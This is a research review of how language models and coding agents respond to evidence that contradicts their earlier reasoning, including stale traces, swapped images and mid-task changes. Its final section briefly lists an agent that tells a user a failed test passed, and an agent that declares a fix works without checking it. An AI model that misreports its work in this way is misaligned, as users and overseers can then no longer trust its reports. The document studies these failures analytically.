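In total, Opus completed 89 of the 165 tasks, or 54%. The experiment can't show how many of the other failures were due to the interruption, because the comparison runs never received the correction. Measuring that would require runs that had the correct request from the start.

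Opus did better when the update came later. Its success rate rose from 47.3% to 57.0% when the researchers moved the update from 20% to 80% of the way through, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 47.3% to 42.4%. Sonnet's drop was eight tasks and could easily be chance.

In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on programming tasks. They paused each agent at one of nine points, saved its history and files, and continued from that state both with and without a change. The change might be a colleague's edit, a new requirement or an outdated test result. All 17 agents succeeded less often after a change, and the table shows seven of them. The last column gives the difference between late and early changes in the share of cases that agents completed both with and without the change. These cases include tasks the agents had finished before the change came.

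| Agent's model | Success without change (%) | Success with change (%) | Late minus early changes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.35 | 24.79 | −20.05 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.01 | 18.33 | −15.43 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.76 | 16.09 | −11.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.22 | 12.56 | −12.53 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 23.65 | 8.63 | +1.60 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 20.50 | 7.97 | +2.20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 19.50 | 6.75 | +2.97 |

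Late changes were clearly worse for the GPT and Claude agents. The other three agents in the table show no such pattern, but they succeeded so rarely that their success rates had little room to fall.

These drops overstate how much agents resist new information, because the changes also made success harder. An agent had to preserve other people's valid work and sometimes check up-to-date evidence before finishing. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol noticed and used a colleague's new code, but later deleted it while fixing the original problem. All 39 original tests passed, but the attempt counted as a failure because Sol hadn't preserved the new code.

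Huang and colleagues then added three measures in turn to help five of the agents. They told the agent that something had changed, let it look at the current state, and finally removed the dialogue from before the change. The last step brought the largest additional gain for four of the five agents, including 5.5 points for MiniMax-M2.7. This supports the idea that old text interferes, since the agents kept their files and lost only the dialogue. Increasing the token budget from 4 million to 16 million tokens added less than 0.3 points. Even with all three measures, the agents succeeded in only 10.9% to 17.5% of cases, so the old dialogue can explain only part of their difficulty.

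## Evidence that contradicts a finished reasoning trace

A program can save a model's reasoning trace and reuse it after the documents it was based on have changed. If the new documents contradict the finished trace, the model has both in front of it and only has to write the answer. Li and colleagues, who ran the Jimmy Fallon test, built 1,100 pairs of conflicting passages to find out which source models follow.

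### Crossing traces with evidence

The questions come from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two datasets that require a model to combine facts from several passages. Li and colleagues edited the passages for each question by entity substitution. They kept the original and edited versions only if a separate model gave the expected answer for each.

The tested model then wrote one reasoning trace from the original passages and one from the edited passages. The researchers kept the pair if each trace stated its own version's answer and not the other one. Finally, the model answered the question with every combination of passage and trace. For Fallon's birthplace, the combinations are:

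| Passage shown when answering | Trace written from | Birthplace in the passage | Birthplace in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Real | Real |
| Edited | Edited | False | False |
| Original | Edited | Real | False |
| Edited | Original | False | Real |

In the last two rows, the passage and the trace conflict, so the answer shows which one the model followed. Testing both directions helps separate the trace's influence from that of stored knowledge. A model that ignored both texts and always gave the real birthplace would match the passage in one conflict and the trace in the other, so it would appear to follow the passage 50% of the time.

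The researchers collected answers in two ways. For *continuation*, they put the current passage in the original prompt, placed the stored trace in the model's thinking block (the part of its output reserved for reasoning), and closed the block so that the model had to answer immediately. For a *separate call*, they turned thinking mode off and sent a new request containing the question, the trace as ordinary text, and the passage, in that order.

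Given the original passage and the reasoning trace from the edited passage, Gemma4-E4B repeated the false birthplace when it answered by continuing the trace, but gave the real one when it answered in a separate call.

### Continuation against a separate call

All three models that answered in both ways showed the same difference. The table gives the share of conflicts in which they followed the current evidence and how much a trace that agreed with the passage raised their accuracy.

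| Model and questions | Follows evidence, continuation (%) | Follows evidence, separate call (%) | Gain from trace, continuation (points) | Gain from trace, separate call (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, HotpotQA | 24.0 | 78.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Gemma4-E4B, HotpotQA | 13.6 | 74.2 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 14.1 | 60.1 | 6.6 | 3.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MuSiQue | 11.8 | 62.1 | 13.7 | 11.1 |
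| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 9.5 | 59.5 | 14.4 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 10.7 | 40.7 | 14.1 | 9.6 |

A common way to test whether a model uses its reasoning is to delete the trace and measure how far accuracy falls. On that test, the gain from the trace differs by at most 4.7 points between continuing the trace and answering in a separate call. Only cases where the passage contradicts the trace show that continuation usually repeats the outdated conclusion. When the trace was right and the passage agreed with it, the separate call lowered accuracy by at most 1.9 points for gpt-oss-20b and Gemma.

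With no reasoning trace, gpt-oss-20b answered 92.0% of the HotpotQA cases correctly by continuation, so it could nearly always read the answer from the passages. It followed the same passages only 24.0% of the time when its thinking block contained a stale trace. Failure to find the evidence therefore can't explain the continuation results.

Retrieval matters more when the prompt also contains distractors, the irrelevant passages that come with each question. On MuSiQue, distractors cut gpt-oss-20b's evidence-following in a separate call from 62.1% to 41.3%. But they also cut its accuracy with no trace from 83.4% to 58.9%, so much of the drop probably reflects difficulty in finding the answer. Surprisingly, Gemma gave the current answer to more MuSiQue questions with distractors when it had a stale trace (52.7%) than when it had none (39.5%). The stale trace may help by naming an intermediate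 fact that the edit left unchanged.

Stored knowledge also has some influence. In the continuation setting on HotpotQA, gpt-oss-20b repeated the stale conclusion in 77.1% of conflicts when that conclusion was the real-world answer, and in 61.7% when it was the invented one. The model usually followed the trace even in the second case, where both the passage and the real-world facts contradicted it.

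The continuation prompt doesn't indicate that the passage has changed. A trace in the thinking block normally comes from reading the text above it, so it is somewhat reasonable for a model to treat the two as consistent. This setup is therefore more like a file that changes without notice than a user's explicit correction in the middle of reasoning.

### Which text comes last

The separate call moves the trace out of the thinking block, puts the evidence last, and gives a new instruction. To isolate the effect of order, Li and colleagues ran separate calls with the evidence before the trace. On HotpotQA, evidence-following fell from 74.2% to 37.8% in Gemma and from 60.1% to 28.8% in Qwen3-14B. Across both question sets, putting the evidence first closed 60% to 91% of these models' gap in evidence-following between a separate call and continuation.

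In gpt-oss-20b it fell only from 78.0% to 70.8%. For that model, most of the gap comes from the thinking block or the instruction, which the researchers did not vary separately. A developer can't assume that moving the evidence to the end of the prompt will be enough.

### How little text it takes

The traces in these experiments were short. Those that Qwen3-14B reused on HotpotQA averaged 68 tokens, or a few sentences. The researchers had asked for concise steps, and they ran gpt-oss-20b at low effort. A brief written conclusion is therefore enough to make a model keep its answer despite contradicting evidence. Longer traces might strengthen the effect, but the study didn't compare short traces with long ones.

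In some models, the final line accounts for most of the trace's effect on the score. When Qwen3-4B answered ordinary MuSiQue questions, it scored 29.9% with its whole trace, 30.0% with only the last line, and 21.4% with everything except the last line. In Qwen3-14B, the information was spread more widely across the trace. On HotpotQA, removing the last line lowered its score by 2.9 points, while removing the whole trace lowered it by 9.4.

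A wrong conclusion in a trace also causes more errors than a missing step. The researchers took traces that had led to correct answers and replaced the answer in each with the title of an irrelevant passage. Qwen3-14B then got 50.7% of those HotpotQA questions wrong, and gave the inserted title in 30.8% of cases, although all the evidence was still in the prompt. Deleting the step closest to the supporting evidence made only 5.5% of the answers wrong.

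### Verifying or reasoning afresh

As a remedy, Li and colleagues instructed the model to compare each step of its trace with the evidence and to follow the evidence where the two conflicted. They also tried starting a new round of reasoning, with the old trace presented as notes that might be outdated or wrong. The table shows how Qwen3-14B resolved the HotpotQA conflicts.

| Method | Repeats the trace (%) | Follows the evidence (%) |
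|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 72.2 | 14.1 |
| Continuation with an instruction to verify | 73.6 | 12.9 |
| Separate call | 34.0 | 60.1 |
| Reasoning afresh | 4.4 | 86.6 |

The instruction to verify didn't help, but the model had no chance to carry it out. The instruction appeared at the top of the prompt, above the stale trace, and the model had to answer as soon as the trace ended. It wrote about nine tokens after the trace, the same as without the instruction. This is good evidence that a warning alone doesn't make a model more likely to revise a conclusion already written in the trace, but it is little evidence about a model that can write out its checks.

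Reasoning again from scratch nearly matched the 90.2% accuracy of the model's original reasoning on the same passages. It roughly doubled the tokens per answer, from 77 to 145 including the reused trace. This adds few tokens when traces are this short, but would add far more when they are long.

In ordinary failures too, the right evidence helps less if it arrives after the model has reasoned. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b write traces from distractors alone, which usually led to wrong answers, and then gave it the right passages. They tested this on 1,578 HotpotQA questions that the model had failed both by continuation and in a separate call. With the right passages beside the old trace, it corrected 4.1% of its answers by continuation and 32.4% in a separate call. When it wrote a new trace from those passages, it corrected about 50% either way. A system that can improve its search results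 should therefore do so before the model starts to reason.

### Altered calculations

Starting the reasoning over works less well when the old result is hard to check. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) changed digits in the final results of correct calculations by DeepSeek-R1. For example, they changed the last 8 to a 9 in 159,973,388,714,262, the result of 38,697,082 × 4,133,991. They then gave a model the question again, with the altered trace as its "previous thought", and let it reason from the start.

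In this example, the model worked through the multiplication correctly until the last addition, where it wrote a sum that was wrong by exactly the altered digit. The researchers call this "compromising thought". The contradicting evidence is the model's own correct working, much as in Garcia's experiments, except that these models could recalculate before answering.

For a one-digit change, a model scores 0.5 if it always resists the change and 1 if it always adopts it. Scores can exceed 1 because severe confusion adds extra points. On word problems, R1 scored 1.00. Warning R1 that its previous thought was wrong and should be ignored lowered the score only to 0.83, while forcing its output to begin by rejecting the earlier reasoning lowered it to 0.50. On multiplication, the same forced opening raised R1's score from 0.75 to 1.08. OpenAI's o3-mini fully resisted the change on word problems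 without a warning (0.50) but did worse with one (0.75).

With only six word problems, a single answer could change these scores considerably. The arithmetic results are also limited, but it makes sense that models resisted more when more digits were wrong. A one-digit discrepancy in a 15-digit product looks like a slip, and a model can't easily tell which calculation contains the error. This may be why fresh reasoning did so much better in the birthplace conflicts, where the model only has to read a passage.

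### Attachment to one's own answer

People often grow more confident in an option just because they chose it, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias. Kumaran and colleagues found the same pattern when Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes. When the model received no advice and could not see its first answer, its confidence was almost exactly right on average. Making the answer visible raised its confidence to about 21 percentage points above the justified level.

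The model showed this bias but was also too sensitive to criticism. When advice contradicted its answer, it switched 85.0% of the time if the answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time if it was visible. Even with the answer visible, its confidence moved about twice as far as Bayes' rule implied, after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing the answer. When its answer was hidden and its confidence was below 0.77, Gemma took advice more often than not even if that advice was right only half the time, which makes it worthless in a choice between two options.

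The two errors partly cancel, so a model can make both and still keep its answer with roughly the right level of confidence. After contradicting advice, the model ended about 30 points too unsure of its answer when that answer was hidden, but only 9 points too sure when it was visible.

The bias disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the visible answer came from a different model. The model then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that a stale trace became easier to overrule when a label identified it as the model's own. Adding "your own earlier reasoning for this question" to the trace in a separate call raised evidence-following by 3.2 to 7.7 points.

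Where the text appears may matter more than how it is labelled. In the latitude task, the answer appeared in the model's own turn, whereas the labelled trace was in the user's message. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that telling a model it had written a text barely affected its judgement of that text, while placing the text in the model's own turn made the judgement noticeably more favourable.

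Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested position with errors such as "1 + 1 = 3", placed either in the user's message or in the model's own response. The measure was

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after an error in the model's own response}}{\text{accuracy after the same error in the user's message}}$$

The blind spot averaged 64.5% in 14 models that were not trained for reasoning. That figure overstates how much it helps to move a model's real mistakes into a user's message. When Tsui did this with errors that models had made and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

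Labels may also matter more when nothing in the context settles the question. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven models arguments against their correct answers to multiple-choice questions. All seven switched more often when told that they had written the argument themselves. The increase averaged 7.1 points, but was only 0.9 for Gemma-4-26B. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tested models on moral dilemmas, which have no agreed answer, and also found them more influenced by views presented as their own earlier judgements. But in the birthplace conflict, a passage states the answer, so it matters less who wrote the trace.

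One result counts against this second explanation. When Kumaran and colleagues repeated the latitude task with fictional cities and listed all 400 latitudes in the prompt, the bias was about as strong as before. However, the model answered only 76% of these questions correctly, so it evidently couldn't look up the values reliably. The position explanation is simpler and has more direct support. The label's wording could also play a part, since "earlier" suggests the reasoning may be out of date. Labelling the trace as another model's work sometimes raised evidence-following by a similar amount.

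### Swapped images

Adding "Wait" after an error reduced the blind spot in Tsui's experiments by 89.3%. A similar phrase did much less for models that reason about pictures. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let models reason about a picture, then replaced the picture with a similar one that had a different answer. They added "Wait, let me check the image again" to the trace and had the models continue from there.

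One question asked whether the bar labelled "Burlywood" was the shortest in a chart, and the model correctly said no. Burlywood was the shortest bar in the replacement chart, but the model described the old bar lengths and kept its answer. The test contains 800 such pairs, and human volunteers found the important difference in every pair they saw.

The table shows the accuracy of two versions of Qwen3-VL-235B, one trained for reasoning and one trained only to follow instructions.

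| What the model received | Reasoning version (%) | Instruction version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New picture, no earlier trace | 88.8 | 81.1 |
| Trace, then "Wait, let me check the image again" | 34.1 | 61.3 |
| Trace, then a notice that the image does not match | 47.8 | 63.1 |
| Trace, then empty markers for a new user turn | 37.9 | 64.0 |
| Trace, then a real user message asking it to look again | 85.4 | 77.9 |

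The reasoning version recovered almost completely after a real user message, even with its whole trace still present. Neither the turn markers nor a strongly worded notice had nearly as large an effect alone. The model could therefore use the new picture but didn't when continuing its own text. Even when the replacement picture was completely unrelated, the model detected the change only 35.6% of the time when continuing its own text, compared with 98.3% after a user message.

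Shi and colleagues also doubled a smaller model's attention to the picture as the model, Qwen3-VL-8B, continued. This raised the reasoning version's accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%, so too little attention to the picture explains part of the failure. Accuracy was still below the 67.5% that this version reached after a user message, which suggests that something else also contributes.

In the same study, the 235B reasoning model's accuracy was 88.8% when the researchers kept none of its trace, and it fell as they kept more. But keeping more of a trace also makes it more likely to include the conclusion, so this experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the conclusion. The recovery after a user message shows that a full trace doesn't prevent a model from using new evidence.

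In every pairing, the reasoning version lost more accuracy than the instruction version. Shi and colleagues describe the reasoning versions as nearly three times as vulnerable, which is true of three of the Qwen3-VL pairs. In the other pairings, the reasoning version's drop was 1.1 to 1.8 times the instruction version's. Each model also continued its own trace, so the comparison mixes the effect of reasoning training with differences in what the models had written.

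### Stronger models

Larger models resist stale traces somewhat better. On HotpotQA pairs that all four Qwen3 sizes could be tested on, the 4-billion-parameter model followed the evidence 8.7% of the time when continuing the trace, compared with 21.4% for the 32-billion-parameter model. This 12.7-point gain is much smaller than the 46 points Qwen3-14B gained from a separate call.

Li and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but only with separate calls. It followed the evidence in 58.4% of conflicts, less often than the much smaller gpt-oss-20b. The rate was 77.9% when the stale trace contained the invented answer and 38.9% when the trace contained the real one. What the model learned in training probably explains much of its apparent tendency to stick with the trace.

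Researchers can't run the continuation test on most commercial models, because the companies don't let users write inside the model's response. Related tests give some reason to expect better results from these models. *When Context Changes* (2026) repeatedly assigns new values to a variable and asks for the current one. On its hardest prompts, GPT-4o returned an old value 32 times out of 36, while GPT-5 and Gemini made no mistakes.

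Commercial models also seem to do well when new evidence arrives as a user message. Gemini 3 Flash scored 86.1% on the swapped pictures when a user asked it to look again, close to its usual 88.5%. *FIGS* (2026), a test of multi-turn conversations, used a judge model to look for cases where a model kept its position despite important new evidence. The judge found none in the evaluation runs, though it detected the failure in transcripts written to contain it.

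## Losing the evidence during long reasoning

When a model's answer contradicts a document, the model may have rejected the relevant line, or it may have failed to find or copy the line after long reasoning. Stronger evidence could help in the first case, but the second requires repeating the line.

Experimenters can distinguish losing evidence from disbelieving it by using facts that the model has no reason to doubt. A random string is ideal because the model has no stored answer or earlier conclusion to compete with it. If the model can retrieve the string before reasoning but not afterwards, the failure can't be disbelief.

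### Looking up a random string

Whitecross and Rahimi used dictionaries that pair numbers with random strings. In one prompt of about 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B correctly solved an equation to get the key 2880. It then listed more than 250 keys and gave the value "aNdVypRo8F", although the real value began with "oWI". The researchers cut the trace right where the model had found the key, then inserted the key and the start of its row in the table. The model wrote the same wrong value.

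The table gives the percentage of correct values. "Short" means inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens and "long" means 64,000 to 128,000. The insertion test covers only problems that the model had solved correctly.

| Model | Direct lookup, short | After a maths problem, short | With key and row inserted, short | Direct lookup, long | After a maths problem, long | With key and row inserted, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
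| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 27.1 | 40.7 | 25.5 | 2.2 | 7.9 |
| Llama-8B trained on R1's outputs | 61.1 | 32.0 | 32.8 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| ProLong-8B | 79.5 | 7.7 | 22.2 | 30.3 | 0.0 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 | 33.0 | 37.7 | 33.8 | 11.9 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 82.2 | 47.6 | 53.2 | 43.2 | 8.8 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 72.9 | 53.4 | 52.5 | 37.0 | 14.9 | 17.9 |

Longer traces didn't consistently come with larger losses in accuracy. On short inputs, ProLong lost 90% of its accuracy after writing an average of 91 more tokens than in a direct lookup. The R1-trained Llama lost about half of its accuracy while writing nearly 2,000 fewer tokens than in a direct lookup. Qwen3-8B lost less with thinking mode on than with it off. Whitecross and Rahimi suggest that text written during reasoning interferes with copying because it resembles the text the model needs, but they didn't test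 this.

Some of the loss also occurs because the models don't always try to look up the value. On short inputs, the R1-trained Llama attempted a lookup in only 41% of the cases where it had solved the maths problem. All of these models are small, so the figures may not apply to current commercial ones.

### Forcing the model to copy

Whitecross and Rahimi's remedy, RecaLLM, lets a model pause its reasoning to copy from its context. The model writes a marker that opens a "recall span", copies some text, and writes a closing marker. Within the span, the program running the model restricts which token can come next. If *c* is the searchable text and *r*<sub>1:k</sub> is the *k* tokens copied so far, the permitted tokens are

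$$\mathcal{A}(c, r_{1:k}) = \{\, v : c_{i:i+k-1} = r_{1:k} \text{ and } c_{i+k} = v \text{ for some } i \,\}$$

The program allows a token *v* only if it follows the copied text somewhere in *c* or is the closing marker. It gives every other token a probability of zero. Once the model has copied "2880," from the table, it can continue only with the real value or stop.

This guarantees that the copied text exists, but not that it is relevant or true. The searchable text includes the model's own earlier output, so a recall span could also copy a stale conclusion.

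The researchers trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to use these spans. They started with about 1,800 reasoning traces that GPT-5.2 had rewritten to include recall spans, and continued with reinforcement learning on 20,000 tasks. The reward was

$$R = 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.4 \cdot \frac{R_{\text{ans}} + R_{\text{ret}}}{2} + 0.4\left(\sqrt{(R_{\text{ans}} + 0.01)(R_{\text{ret}} + 0.01)} - 0.01\right)$$

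where *R*<sub>ans</sub> scores the answer and *R*<sub>ret</sub> scores whether the model copied the right evidence. A correctly formatted response with the right answer and the right evidence earns 1. With the right answer but none of the right evidence, it earns only about 0.44.

After training, the Qwen model's accuracy on lookups that followed a maths problem rose from 23.0% to 97.6% on short inputs and from 7.5% to 86.3% on long ones. The training had included this kind of task, so results on outside benchmarks are a better test. The model's average score rose from 81.8 to 92.8 on RULER and from 37.4 to 53.5 on HELMET, two collections of long-input tasks. These tests used inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, although no training input exceeded about 10,000. The Llama model also improved on average, but its summarising score fell from 39.2 to 31.0.

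The reward for finding evidence improved the average score more than the copying restriction did. Across the ten kinds of training task, the Qwen model averaged 71.3 with both, 65.5 without the evidence reward and 69.4 without the restriction. Removing the restriction cut accuracy on lookups after reasoning from 92.8% to 72.1%, but raised the score on questions that combine several passages from 62.2 to 70.2. Exact copying seems to work better for random strings than for prose. None of these tests measured whether a model changes its conclusion after copying a passage that contradicts it.

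### Distractors

Irrelevant text can also make evidence harder to use. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distractors to 11 existing test sets and ran seven reasoning models on them. Each distractor was a random document, an unrelated chat, or a text that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

The texts resembling the question usually did the most harm. They lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 77.8 to 48.0. On MuSiQue its score fell from 87.3 to 37.4, while on AIME mathematics problems it fell only from 87.7 to 83.2.

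The paper's headline drop of "up to 80%" is for the R1-trained Llama-8B. The figure depends on using a harmonic mean, which one score near zero can pull down sharply. With an ordinary average, the same scores fall by 45%.

Models reasoned for longer and answered less accurately when the distractor was more similar to the question. Lee and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning often does harm in noisy settings. But they varied the distractors, not the length of the reasoning, so the distractors may have caused both the longer reasoning and the errors.

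As in RecaLLM, rewarding a model for identifying useful text helped. With distractors resembling the question, Qwen3-4B averaged 24.6 before training, 31.5 after training that rewarded only the final answer, and 33.4 when training also rewarded finding the right information.

### Fewer checks in a long context

Models can also do worse when the distracting text is obviously irrelevant. In *Reasoning Shift*, the long inputs that shortened reasoning traces were passages from Shakespeare's plays. In Qwen3-32B, the part of the trace before the first candidate answer shrank by 12.4%, and the part after it shrank by 36.1%. The shortening therefore mostly affected the stage where the model would normally check its answer.

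To test whether the plays caused this directly, the researchers took nearly finished traces, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model write 64 new ones. The model stopped reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with no added text and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. The trace was the same in both cases, so the added text must have made the model stop sooner.

Forcing another check only partly solved the problem. After the researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to Gemma 4 31B's traces, the model scored 68.3% with the plays still in its context and 71.8% with them removed. They also trained Olmo-3-7B on problems with irrelevant text. This brought its trace length almost back to normal, but it was still less accurate with the plays (93.8%) than without them (96.1%).

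The models hadn't lost any evidence in these experiments, since the whole problem was in the prompt and they identified the plays as irrelevant. But a model that checks its answer less has fewer chances to detect a document that contradicts that answer. Long contexts could make models appear to resist contradicting evidence even when they can still find it.

### Where the contradicting sentence appears

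If a model simply disbelieved a sentence, the sentence's position in a document should make little difference. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, varied both position and believability. They placed two facts in long texts made from books and asked models to answer a question and cite the lines they had used. For example, one fact might be that a character is vegan, and the other might describe a dish. The description was true in the ordinary version (brandade contains salted cod) and false in the contradictory version (falafel contains minced lamb).

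Average accuracy fell from 76.2% with true descriptions to 69.2% with false ones. The share of responses with both a correct answer and correct citations fell from 49.9% to 44.0%. The drop tended to be larger when the description was a third or two-thirds of the way through the text than at the beginning or end. This suggests some models had trouble finding the false sentence.

The seven-point drop in accuracy may come entirely from models missing evidence rather than disbelieving it. A model that misses the sentence about brandade can still answer correctly from stored knowledge, which isn't possible for falafel, so accuracy would fall even if every model believed everything it found. Citations don't show whether the models disbelieved the evidence either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the true description only 21.4% of the time, but it may have left out the citation because the fact was already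 in its stored knowledge.

In this study, asking for up to three sentences of reasoning before the cited answer raised accuracy on two-step questions by an average of 12.3 points, and every model improved. Reasoning can help a model work out what to look for, such as a vegan when the question is about a fish dish. The algebra in Whitecross and Rahimi's experiment also identified the key, but it filled the context with other numbers.

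### Declining attention to images

When the evidence is an image, researchers can track how much attention a model gives it while reasoning. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. The reasoning models did worse on five tests of perception. In the examples the researchers analysed, a reasoning model gave the image less attention than an ordinary model did, and still less when they altered its internal activations to lengthen its reasoning trace. The model correctly reported a grey wall with a normal trace, but answered incorrectly with a longer one.

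Accuracy usually rose and then fell as Liu and colleagues lengthened the reasoning traces. The perception tests only covered traces of up to about 300 tokens. Models did worse with an empty trace than with a normal one, so some reasoning helped them interpret pictures.

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, stopped models at several points in their reasoning and made them answer. On two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail, accuracy peaked partway through the trace and then fell by more than 2 points. They call this decline "visual forgetting" and consider it the fundamental limit on reasoning about images. But showing the image again at four points in the trace raised average accuracy by only about 1.5 points over ordinary reasoning, which is too small a gain to support that claim.

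Attention to the image also falls partly because the text gets longer. Attention weights always sum to one, so the image's share tends to shrink as the text grows, as *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) points out. If a model spread its attention evenly over 1,000 image tokens and 100 question tokens, the image would get 91% of it. After 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the image would get 48%, even though the model would be no less able to use it.

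A better test is to remove the image partway through and see whether accuracy drops. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2026) did this with eight models. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then declined. Deleting all the image tokens during generation could remove up to 59% of the input while reducing accuracy only very slightly, presumably because the models had already extracted the relevant information from the image.

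A model that stops attending to an image can't correct an early misreading of it. In an example from *Remember-R1* (2026), a model described a blue sphere that wasn't in the image and then included it when counting the spheres. The paper's training method reduced such errors and kept more attention on the image, although attention still fell as the reasoning trace grew.

### Which failures lost evidence can explain

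Loss of evidence is a good explanation when a model invents a value or misquotes a document, especially if the model is small and the input is long. It may also matter for agents, since a test result can appear many thousands of tokens before the final answer.

Losing the evidence explains only part of the failure with swapped pictures. Doubling the model's attention to the new picture restored less accuracy than a user message asking it to look again.

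The conflicts over facts such as Jimmy Fallon's birthplace are harder to judge. Without a trace, gpt-oss-20b could nearly always find the answer in the passages, but Whitecross and Rahimi's results show that even a short trace can disrupt a later lookup. Stronger evidence comes from a separate call, in which gpt-oss-20b still usually followed the passage even when the stale trace came after it. This means that having the trace in the context didn't usually prevent the model from finding the answer.

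Lost evidence can't explain cases where a model discusses the evidence in its trace and then disregards it, as some models did with the corrections from Wu and colleagues. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) similarly reports that when a picture lacked critical information, models rechecked their reasoning more often but still tended to answer instead of abstaining. Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned an impossible confidence interval but still endorsed its source, so showing it the interval again would probably not have helped.

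## Software agents that reason instead of checking

In most experiments so far, researchers gave the model the contradicting evidence. A coding agent has to produce most of its evidence itself by running commands. It can therefore rerun a test if it loses the result, but it can also avoid contradicting evidence by never running the test.

Suppose a user reports that a program crashes on dates in leap years. A careful agent reads the relevant code, runs a test that reproduces the crash, edits the code and runs the test again. If the test still fails, the agent rethinks its explanation of the bug and tries another edit. Once the test passes, it runs the project's other tests and tells the user what it changed. There are several ways for a test result to have no effect on this process:

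- The agent decides that its edit must work and never runs the test.
- It runs the test but misreads the output, or carries on as if the test had passed.
- It reads the failure correctly but blames something else, such as a fault that existed before it started.
- It knows that the test failed but tells the user that it passed.

An agent that skips a test hasn't rejected any evidence, although the user may end up with the same broken program as if it had. An agent that blames a failed test on an older fault can be right, since some projects contain tests that were already failing.

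### The overthinking score

In February 2025, Cuadron and colleagues described a dilemma agents face between acting and reasoning about what an action would do. They ran 19 models with the same scaffold, OpenHands, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues that people had checked for quality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each trajectory, without knowing whether the fix had worked, and scored it from 0 to 10 on how much the agent relied on its own reasoning instead of feedback.

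The judge looked for three patterns. In "analysis paralysis", the agent keeps planning and makes little progress. In "rogue actions", it issues several commands in one turn without waiting for the result of each. In "premature disengagement", it ends the task because it predicts success or failure, without checking. In one example from the judge's instructions, an agent gets a score of 10 because it receives an indentation error, writes "This fixes it!" and ends the task.

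Reasoning models had an average score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for other models. The paper's text gives the difference as "nearly three times higher", but the averages in its table differ by a factor of about 1.6. For each extra point, the share of issues resolved was lower by about 8 percentage points for reasoning models and 16 for the others. Four experts scored 20 of the trajectories by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with the judge's.

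### What the score measures

The score combines excessive planning with disregard of feedback, and it can fail to reflect the second. According to the judge's instructions, an agent that applies the same fix three times and gets the same error each time should score 0 because it waits for feedback between attempts, even though it has learned nothing from the errors. An agent that responds to an error by issuing two commands at once can score 10, even if it reads both results carefully afterwards.

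The link to failure is also only a correlation. Smaller models had higher scores, and a weak model may both plan aimlessly and fail for reasons unrelated to feedback. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) shows how such correlations can mislead. For every agent in that study, failed attempts were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%, but hard tasks produce both long attempts and failures. When attempts at the same task were compared, the successful ones were longer than the failed ones on 263 of 416 tasks.

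The study's closest comparisons give little sign that training for reasoning raises the overthinking score. R1 scored about the same as V3, which shares its base model. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scored 2.28, while Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 2.31. The smaller models trained on R1's outputs did score higher than the ordinary Qwen2.5 family, averaging 6.7 compared with 5.0. Cuadron and colleagues suggest that R1 scored low because it is very large and had little reinforcement learning on software tasks.

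More reasoning did not raise the score either. OpenAI's o1 averaged 2.43 at high effort and 2.77 at low effort. The low-effort score is therefore 14% higher, although the paper reports 35%. The difference is small compared with the scores' standard deviation of about 3, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if longer reasoning made an agent ignore its environment. o1 also resolved more issues at high effort (29.1%) than at low effort (21.0%). However, OpenAI hides o1's reasoning trace, so the judge had access only to its actions and visible text. Even very long planning in the hidden trace would not have raised the score directly.

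### Changing how the agent issues commands

Switching to native function calling made a much bigger difference than changing the reasoning effort. The model then sends each command as a structured request, in a format its developer supports directly, instead of writing it as text in a format described in the prompt. Function calling raised o1's resolution rate at high effort from 29.1% to 47.7% and lowered its overthinking score from 2.43 to 1.05.

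This doesn't necessarily mean that o1 became more open to evidence. A structured interface may simply make it less likely to write several commands in one turn, one of the patterns the judge penalised. Cuadron and colleagues also doubt that function calling explains the whole improvement, because it raised o1's score only from 36% to 41% on a separate benchmark of multi-turn tool use.

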